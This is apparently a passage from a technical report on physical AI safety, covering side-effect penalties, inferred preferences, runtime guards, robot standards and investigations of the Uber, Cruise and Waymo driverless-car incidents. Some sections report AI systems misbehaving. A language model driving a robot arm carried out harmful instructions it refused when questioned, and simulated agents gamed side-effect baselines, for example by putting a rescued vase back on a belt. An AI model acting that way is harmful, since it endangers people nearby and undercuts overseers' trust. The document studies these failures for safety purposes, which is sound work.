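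Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that inverse reward design also assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator included the play area and the children, but the designers forgot to penalise hitting them. The program would treat this omission as evidence that the designers didn't mind. The method can protect people when the simulator left something out, but it treats harm that the designers forgot to penalise in the simulator as permitted.

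The robot's caution also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Unfamiliar objects, such as a Christmas tree or a visitor's suitcase, turn up every day in an ordinary building, and a delivery robot that avoided them all might never reach the lift.

Judging the worst case also requires a baseline. One baseline the researchers tried gives the starting position the same value under every plausible reward, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. They see this as an advantage, and it is one for a robot facing lava, but stopping isn't safe for a robot holding a patient halfway between a bed and a wheelchair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will eventually need to ask the designer questions, which seems right, though someone then has to be available to answer.

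### Reading preferences from a room

The way people keep their surroundings is evidence of what they care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase, but Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact.

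Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five. Its chance of surviving 20 crossings would be 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If Alice is careful, it would almost certainly survive them. An intact vase is therefore nearly 90 times as likely if she cares about it.

The program does this for every preference it considers. If θ is a possible set of preferences and s_0 is the room as the robot finds it, then

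p(s_0 | θ) = the sum, over all pasts that end in s_0, of the probability of that past given θ

It chooses the θ that makes the present room most likely, and adds the inferred reward to the one in the robot's instructions.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on small grids. One penalised any change to the room, and the other penalised changes that made some situations harder to reach. In one test, a toy train ran around a track, and the robot that penalised change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. In another, Alice had used a battery to keep the train going. The robot that inferred her preferences delivered a fresh battery when the train needed one, but the other two treated this as a side effect to avoid.

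The new method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the program couldn't learn her preference from its survival, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because it then considered pasts in which she might have passed the vase.

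*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another example. If a room has a paved path and a spotless carpet leading to the same place, people have probably been avoiding the carpet on purpose. The delivery robot might likewise find trolley marks all along the corridor and none in the play area. But children are harder to protect this way than vases. A room full of healthy children is weaker evidence that everyone has been careful, because an injured child goes home, whereas a broken vase may stay broken. The method also misses things that people value but didn't bring about, such as the oxygen in the air, an example from Shah and colleagues.

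In these experiments, the researchers gave the program an exact model of the room and a list of features to count, such as broken vases. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of this help by training neural networks to pick out features and reconstruct earlier actions. From a single observed state, their program could reproduce a simulated robot's skill, which is a way of doing something rather than a prohibition.

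### Charging for side effects

The penalty on making situations harder to reach comes from Krakovna and colleagues. It doesn't require any evidence about what people want. The robot's reward at each step becomes

r − β × d

where r is the task reward, β is a weight and d is the damage. To calculate d, the program compares the present situation with a baseline, such as the situation if the robot had done nothing. For every possible state of the world, it measures how much harder that state has become to reach, counts improvements as zero, and takes the average.

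Suppose that breaking a vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, so d is 0.5, and that β is 10. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 5 points, and a robot that would lose only 2 points by walking around it will do that instead. If breaking some eggs carries the same penalty but an omelette earns 50 points, the robot will break the eggs, which an absolute ban on irreversible actions would have prevented.

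The average over states matters because a simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire. If a recipe requires breaking an egg, the simpler penalty gives the robot no further reason to avoid the fire.

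The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a robot that compares the world with its starting state may interfere with people. In one of the 2018 experiments, some robots with that baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. In another, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have smashed in that world.

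The researchers fixed both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step, and adding a prediction of delayed effects. But if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because that is compared with crashing.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found another fault in the step-by-step baseline. In their example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. They therefore recommended going back to a baseline in which the robot never acted. No baseline in the two papers works in every case, and the later paper leaves open how to define inaction for a machine with no obvious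 way to do nothing.

Someone must also choose β. The 2020 paper uses the highest value that still lets the robot finish its task, because above that level the robot does better by giving up.

The penalty has a more basic weakness as protection for people. A version that counts only permanent effects does not penalize a bruise that heals or a fright that passes. Even for lasting harm, the average gives every state equal weight, though people care far more about some than others. The 2018 paper suggests giving states different weights and learning them from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to tell the robot what matters.

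### Knowledge that a robot has but doesn't use

Many robot policies now start from models trained on enormous amounts of human text and images. These models already contain many of the requirements designers forget to write down. For example, a language model can explain, without a demonstration, why a knife shouldn't go in a toy basket.

Putting safety knowledge into words is easier than getting a robot to act on it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large test of such knowledge. It also used models to generate "constitutions", sets of rules in plain language, from examples of undesirable situations. But a written rule protects people only if it affects how the robot moves, and robot policies usually learn to move by imitation. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that imitation reproduces only the behaviour in the demonstrations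 and does nothing explicit to keep the robot safe in use.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the background knowledge carries over to actions. They built 51 risky household scenarios and paired each with safe versions that required the same movements. In one pair, the robot is told to put a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The instruction names the objects without mentioning the danger. Because the movements match, lack of skill can't explain why a robot would use the tray but avoid the cooktop.

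The researchers also recorded how far the robot got. They counted an attempt when it came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and a commitment when it reached a point where the harm was nearly irreversible. A robot that carried the power bank to the cooktop and dropped it at the last moment therefore didn't count as safe. This avoids the problem in *MANIGUARD*, where idle robots looked safe.

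The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only, and tested them on 10 of the pairs. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers found the same pattern on a physical robot arm. The models had learned to put one object on another, and nothing in their training taught them to treat a hot cooktop differently from a tray.

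Adding examples of refusal didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues mixed safe demonstrations with an equal number of runs in which the robot approached the dangerous object and then withdrew, but the models relied on superficial cues when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

These models were fairly small and had been retrained to produce movements. A frontier language model that controls a robot directly might do better, since it keeps its full ability to reason. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an inexpensive robot arm. The model saw camera images and chose one movement at a time. Grover gave it three instructions, five times each: put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, put chocolate on the cat's food platter, and put a knife in the toy basket.

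GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four, three times with the vitamins and once with the chocolate. The other 11 failed because the arm couldn't manage the task, so a better arm would probably have done more harm. Grover also reports on RoboHarm, an earlier test in which the same model refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60. It stabbed a baby doll in 17 of the 20 trials where it was told to.

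Grover then showed the model the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, naming the harm and who was at risk every time. It agreed to all 15 harmless instructions that Grover used for comparison.

With 15 trials, the true refusal rate while acting could be as high as 20 per cent, but chance can't explain a difference between 0 and 15 refusals. The two prompts also differed in more than timing. Asking "Would you carry it out?" invites a judgement about safety. The prompt for controlling the arm told the model to work towards the user's goal and allowed it to give up only if the goal was impossible. It also told the model that a scorer would judge its success. Grover did not test whether a simple reminder to act safely would have eliminated the difference. *SafeStage* (2026), another robot benchmark, allows that comparison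 by running each task with no safety wording, with a general request to be safe, and with the specific hazard spelled out.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it was more careful about moving the arm than about preventing the harm. Across 464 steps, it mentioned grasping in 95 per cent and the harm in 3 (0.6 per cent). Of its 44 cautious sentences, 42 concerned the arm's movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. In one trial, it planned to make sure no cats were around before putting down the chocolate, but never checked.

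## Safety limits enforced on the machine itself

A runtime guard is a separate mechanism on the deployed machine that blocks or limits the policy's actions after the policy has chosen them, so it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. In Grover's test, a guard that kept the gripper closed whenever it held chocolate over the cat's platter would have worked whatever the model had planned, as long as the guard could recognise chocolate.

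### Limits on force, torque and speed

The simplest guards cap a number. Suppose a policy asks a motor for a torque T, or turning force, and the cap is T_lim. The motor then receives

T′ = max(min(T, T_lim), −T_lim)

If torque is capped at 3 newton-metres, a request for 5 becomes 3 and a request for −5 becomes −3. A low cap limits the damage a robot can do but makes it slower at its job. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues therefore gave a simulator-trained robot a low cap at first and raised it only as the robot proved safe.

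Their method needs a rule that a program can check, such as "keep the cup upright". Let p_u be the share of time steps in which the robot breaks the rule. Held and colleagues assume that damage happens only while the robot is breaking it, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the cap. With suitable units, the expected damage is then at most p_u × T_lim. To keep it within a damage budget D, the program sets

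T_lim = D / p′_u

where p′_u is a pessimistic forecast of p_u after the next update. The forecast starts from the measured rate. It adds the chance of a torque that the old cap would have cut off and the chance of an action that the old policy wouldn't have taken, and counts all of these as unsafe. With a budget of 0.5 and a forecast of 50 per cent, the cap is 1 newton-metre. The forecast has to fall to about 17 per cent before the cap can reach 3, and the cap drops again if the robot gets worse.

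Held and colleagues trained a robot arm in a simulator to swirl a cup without tilting it. They then moved the policy to a second simulator, where the arm's masses and damping were 10 to 100 times lower. The torque cap started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise by at most 5 per cent per update, so it took at least 70 updates, or nearly an hour of robot time, to reach 3 newton-metres. Expected damage stayed within the limit of 0.5 under this rising cap but exceeded it under a fixed cap of 3 newton-metres, especially early on. It also exceeded the limit when either part of the forecast was left out.

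The physical robot, a PR2, had much more friction than the simulated one and needed a starting cap of 1.8 newton-metres to move properly. This was above the budget of 1.3, so the robot started without the method's usual protection. A cap below the budget is safe even if the robot breaks the rule at every step, but at 1.8 it had to follow the rule at least 28 per cent of the time. The robot stayed within budget in all three runs. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, while a robot with no torque limit spilled 18.2.

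The torque cap depends only on the rule that the program measures. If the arm learned to keep the cup perfectly upright while hitting a bystander on every turn, p_u would fall and the cap would rise.

Caps also have to suit the type of contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, distinguishes contact in which a body part can recoil from contact in which the robot clamps it against something, according to the text reproduced by Certifico. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter, but it helps much less when a hand is trapped against a wall, because a slow motor can press as hard as a fast one. Clamping therefore needs a limit on force.

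### Keeping a distance

A robot can avoid contact by slowing down or stopping before a person reaches it. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that the specification permits between a person and any dangerous moving part. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

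S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since moved most of that specification into a full standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. The separation distance is in a mandatory annex, while the contact limits are in an annex that only gives guidance. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes a matching American standard from October 2025.

The ISO standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. The delivery robot works in a quite different setting, but its designers could use the same arithmetic. Suppose it drives at 1.5 metres per second on the polished floor by the lift, and its guard takes 0.1 seconds to react. The robot needs 38 cm and, if it brakes evenly, 0.507 seconds to stop. The last three values in the table are invented.

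| Term | What it allows for | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person walks at 1.6 m/s until the robot has stopped: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.507) | 0.97 m |
| S_r | The robot keeps moving while the guard reacts: 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| S_s | The robot brakes | 0.38 m |
| C | A hand or arm reaches in before the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | The sensor misjudges the person's position | 0.10 m |
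| Z_r | The robot misjudges its own position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Total | 2.47 m |

The person's walking adds more to the required distance than the robot's own movement, so the guard is very sensitive to mistakes about braking. If the designers took the stopping distance of 19 cm from the simulator, the formula would give 1.88 metres. That is about 60 cm too short, because the real robot slides 19 cm further than they expected and the person keeps walking for the extra quarter of a second it takes to stop.

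The specification allows the guard to recalculate the distance as speeds change. At 0.5 metres per second, the delivery robot would need only 1.49 metres, so it could slow down as someone approached instead of stopping 2.47 metres away. Both distances assume the person is walking. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the robot at full speed would need 3.3 metres.

### A guard that watches body parts

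Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, built a safety system that slows a robot when someone comes too close. A camera records the workspace in colour and depth, and a neural network locates the person or individual parts of their body. The robot slows to a speed at which a collision should stay within the specification's force and pressure limits. It might still hit the person, but too gently to injure them if those limits are right.

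Bricher and Müller tried four types of neural network with a KUKA robot arm on a screwing task. Their guard shortened the task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment, which often keeps a robot slow even when a collision is unlikely. This result measures productivity, not how many injuries the guard would prevent. They acknowledge that they tested few people on few tasks, that their work is a feasibility study, and that the guard has no safety certification.

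They also measured how long the guard took to react. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb, the camera detected the flash, and the clock ran until the arm had slowed down. They repeated this for five minutes with each network and recorded the longest delay. These tests may not have included the worst case, such as a delay caused by failing hardware. Bricher and Müller note that the standards for safety-related control systems require an allowance for such faults.

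### Replacing a forbidden action

A shield checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. For the delivery robot, the shield could predict where the next command would take the robot and whether the robot could still stop before the forbidden strip by the lift. If not, the shield would apply the brakes. Checking only whether the next position was permitted would be too late, because a robot travelling at full speed 10 cm from the strip can no longer avoid entering it.

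Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained a shield of this kind for simulated legged robots. One policy learned to walk, and another, the protective policy, learned only to keep the robot from falling. A safety estimator predicted how safe the robot would be if the walking policy took one more step and the protective policy then took over. When the prediction fell below a threshold, the protective policy took control. It handed control back only when the prediction rose above a separate threshold, because a single threshold made the robot switch rapidly between the two policies.

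In a new environment, the robot began with the protective policy alone and gradually gave the walking policy more control. Finding the thresholds took at most two unsafe trials. Yu and colleagues report that with other methods, the robot either failed to adapt or fell more often. They tested only in simulation, and they assume that the protective policy copes with unfamiliar conditions better than the walking policy does, which is plausible for standing upright. However, they defined "safe" in terms of the robot's height and tilt and which parts of it touched the ground, so a robot that struck a person but kept its balance would count as safe.

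Engineers can prove stronger guarantees for some shields. According to Kim and colleagues, runtime shields offer rigorous protection when the machine's dynamics match the model, but formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. A shield's predictions can also repeat the simulator's mistakes. A shield that used Miller and colleagues' original simulator to predict the effect of pushing the wheelchair would allow the push, because the simulated chair couldn't tip.

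### Restricting where and when a machine works

The delivery robot's designers could put a virtual fence around the play area. The robot would then go around the area no matter how much time a shortcut would save, without having to detect children. The designers could add the fence in minutes without retraining the policy, and remove it at night when the children had gone home. This may be the best remedy, since it adds only two seconds to each trip.

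The fence, though, protects the children only while they are in the area it covers. If a class lined up in the corridor on a rainy day, the robot would need another safeguard.

Driverless-car companies restrict where their cars can go, and warehouses do the same with humanoid robots. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes trials of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, at Amazon warehouses. Digit has all-round vision and can carry containers, but it still works only in partly separated areas because of safety concerns. Separating robots from people is practical in a warehouse, where the owner decides who goes where, but much less so in someone's kitchen.

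### Detecting the person

All the distance calculations depend on a sensor detecting people. In Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the standards leave the detection method to whoever integrates the robot. One of the institute's set-ups used laser scanners to detect people at ankle level. This would work well for people walking around a factory, but someone lying on a bed would be above the scanners' level.

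Even a sensible correction for sensor errors can cause a program to miss people. Bricher and Müller's camera sometimes produces false depth readings close to zero, so their program ignores every reading below a threshold. If a real hand came that close to the camera, the program would ignore it too.

Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted robots to keep less distance from machines than from people, since hitting a machine causes only financial loss. They used thermal cameras to tell the two apart and could detect a person up to 4 metres away. But clothes, helmets and masks hide body heat, so the robot might mistake someone in a thick coat with their back to the camera for a machine and come closer. A guard that treats every moving object as a person avoids this mistake, but it also stops the robot unnecessarily for objects such as trolleys.

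### When stopping is dangerous

A guard also needs a safe action to switch to. Cutting the power usually works for a robot arm bolted to the floor. But a walking robot may fall over if it loses power, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

A safety device can itself make a robot fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company added an external safety controller to Digit, which previously had only a remote emergency stop. If the controller had trouble communicating with Digit, the robot would fall.

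Limiting a humanoid's walking speed does little to reduce the danger from a fall. A 68 kg robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has about 8.5 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 470 joules, 55 times as much. The separation distance would also have to cover the length of the falling body, which could be far more than the robot's stopping distance.

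### When touching people is the task

A robot that lifts patients can't keep its distance from them, so its safeguards have to rely mainly on limiting force, pressure and speed. ISO/TS 15066 offers limited help because it does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles may be useful elsewhere (ISO, 2016).

A single force limit doesn't work well either. A 50 kg patient weighs about 490 newtons, so a robot carrying them on two arms must support about 245 newtons with each. With the delivery robot's limit of 50 newtons per arm, the robot couldn't lift anyone heavier than about 10 kg. Raising the limit to 250 newtons would let it lift the patient, but would also let it squeeze their wrist with the same force.

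The guard therefore needs data on which body part the robot is touching and how widely the force is spread. A force of 245 newtons spread over 300 square centimetres of forearm is a pressure of about 0.8 newtons per square centimetre. If the patient rests with the same force on a hard edge with an area of 5 square centimetres, the pressure is 49 newtons per square centimetre, which could injure them. The robot needs touch sensors along its arms to distinguish these cases, and the policy of AIREC, the bed-to-wheelchair robot, had none.

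Reducing the torque can also be dangerous. Held and colleagues assume that a weaker robot does less damage, which is reasonable for one swirling a cup. But a robot carrying a patient could drop them if it lowered its torque limit after a few mistakes.

The safe action depends on the task. A robot that scratches an itch can usually pull its arm away, but one holding a patient between a bed and a wheelchair can't let go. It could hold still for a while, but the patient may be in pain or slipping. The best response is probably to lower them onto the nearest suitable surface, which is itself a difficult skill. If engineers train that skill in the same simulator as the lifting policy, the guard may fail for the same reasons as the policy.

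Designers will have to choose many of these limits themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that ISO is revising its 12-year-old safety requirements for personal care robots. The proposed revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that these omissions are a problem. They seem serious for robots that lift people, although any limit would have to allow for the difference between a healthy adult's skin and a frail patient's.

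### Standards for walking robots in late 2026

ISO has not yet published a safety standard specifically for walking robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing industrial robot standards don't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028.

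The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even the finished standard will not cover a humanoid that helps someone out of bed at home. ISO plans a separate part on integrating the robots into a workplace.

China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October that the country's market regulator had recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Many of the other figures in the newspaper's account concern ability rather than safety. For example, a robot should succeed in at least 85 per cent of attempts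 to grasp fragile or easily deformed objects.

One of the six standards specifies a simulated test platform so that different companies can test their robots in the same scenes under the same rules. This should make comparisons fairer, though in *MANIGUARD* the simulator poorly predicted violations on a physical arm.

None of the six standards is a mandatory safety standard, but China has proposed some. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes nine projects that the industry ministry opened for comment from 3 to 9 December 2026. The projects cover subjects including mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require a user to actively confirm intimate physical contact. If that includes washing or lifting someone, the standard will need to specify who can confirm for a patient with dementia.

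These are proposals to write standards, and robots may be deployed before the standards are in place. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), Chinese developers had produced more than 400 humanoid models by July. The government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, three months before the first six standards take effect.

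## Driverless cars among pedestrians and schoolchildren

Driverless cars already share the streets with children, cyclists and people who cross in the wrong place, and investigators have published detailed accounts of some of their failures. From the accounts of three cases, involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo, we can ask whether the car lacked a safety requirement, had one but met it badly, or encountered a situation nobody had modelled. The accounts describe what the software did on the road but include little or nothing about how the companies trained it, so we can't tell from them whether a simulator caused the failures.

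### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that the system reported no sensor failures.

The software failed to predict where she was going. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software sorted each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along it. It gave "other" objects no goal, so it treated them as standing still. It also gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk.

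Whenever an object changed class, the software also stopped using its earlier positions. The woman changed class again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and standing still |
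| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's self-driving car was 74 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at about 45 mph. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, less than half the software's limit of 7, would have stopped it just short of her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop or steer around her. The software then suppressed braking for a full second while it checked the hazard, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The car then began to slow only gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and it hit her at 39 mph.

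WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The path-prediction software lacked this requirement even though people at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. The company used motorised dummies to train its test operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road.

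The omission was partial, since the software might have predicted the crossing from her speed and direction if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian. The gap therefore mattered most when the classifier was unreliable, as it was with a person pushing a bicycle at night.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for any pedestrian crossing the road, to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to remove the one-second delay. Uber then recreated the crash in simulation. The updated software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. So Uber could simulate this kind of crossing once it had a reason to. But rerunning a known crash is an easy test, because the engineers knew exactly what the software had to handle.

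The NTSB named the operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She was in the driver's seat, looking down at her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It reasoned that a car under development will make mistakes, so safety depends on whatever catches them. Uber had removed two such protections by cutting the crew from two people to one and switching off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software drove. The case is good evidence that a requirement was missing from the design, but a more attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or at least a full-speed impact.

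The Uber case is weaker evidence about training, because the NTSB does not describe how Uber trained its classifier, and the goals and the braking delay look like rules that engineers wrote by hand.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and that car hit her too. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

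Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the causes. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But it misclassified its collision with her as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the pedestrian had fallen out of view of the car's lidar. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The car also misjudged its location. It was already in the lane next to the kerb and had little reason to move.

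Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. The right response here was an emergency stop, which the car was able to make, but it pulled over because it had misidentified the collision. The car's failure was mainly in how it met a requirement.

A simpler rule, requiring the car to stay still after a collision until it had accounted for every person nearby, could have protected her despite that mistake. The car had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead and lost track of her at the moment of a collision. That should have been enough to keep it still, however the software classified the collision. The published findings don't establish whether Cruise had ever trained or tested its software with a simulated person under a car. Many simulators end each rollout at the first collision, and a simulator that did so could not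 have produced the second half of this accident.

Cruise's record before the accident gave little warning. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems disrupted it in several meetings, and the staff did not point out the dragging themselves. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The lawyers found no proof of a deliberate cover-up, but regulators who haven't heard about a danger can't require other companies to deal with it.

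### A school bus and a rule about not getting in the way

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers have to stop and stay stopped, because a child may be about to cross the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop sign, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

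Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to software designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and would set off again to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out.

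The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking a priority vehicle.

A car's behaviour can change when its predictions get better or worse, even if its safety rules stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a waiting car loses 3 points for setting off too early and 10 × p points for staying, where p is its estimate of the probability that it is in the way. If the old prediction method puts p at 0.1, the car would lose 1 point by staying, so it stays. If the new method puts p at 0.5, it would lose 5 points by staying, so it sets off. Waymo has not said that its software uses points like these, but some comparison between waiting long enough and keeping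 out of the way must have come out wrong.

The company's cars were required to stop for school buses and not to obstruct them. Both requirements were reasonable, but the software had no firm rule about which took priority. Engineers who tested each requirement separately could have passed both, because the problem arose only when a car was already waiting and the prediction was wrong.

Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. In the invented example, the car would check for the signals first and add up the points only if there weren't any. The fix was in every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event on 22 September. Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems and knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour, but no collisions.

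The recall report doesn't cover how Waymo trained the new prediction method or whether it had tested the August release on simulated school buses. A simulated bus that moved like any other vehicle might have hidden the problem, since simulated road users often lack the reactions and customs of real ones. That is a guess, and an untested combination of two features could just as easily have been the cause.

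### What Austin asked for

The school district in Austin, Texas, had fitted its buses with cameras that record passing vehicles, so it could count violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. By late November it had documented 19. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

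The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children usually travel. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, lists milder options, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using online bus-tracking services to route cars away from buses. Like the virtual fence around the delivery robot's play area, these would have protected children without anyone having to find the fault in the software.

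The violations continued after the fix. In January 2026, Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the district's count at 20.

### A remote human says "No"

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The account is preliminary, and NTSB may revise it.

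A school bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars going the same way as the bus then drove past it.

The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. It sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

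The November update dealt with cars that set off to get out of a bus's way. In this incident, the car set off after an employee more than a thousand miles away gave it the wrong answer, so the update could have worked perfectly and still not prevented it. The requirement was in place and the car obeyed it at first, so the system, which here included the employee, had again met a requirement badly.

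Ramakrishnan and colleagues recommended that an agent ask for help when it may be in a blind spot, but this protects people only if the overseer answers correctly. NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant said "No". The prompt asks two things at once, so the assistant could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

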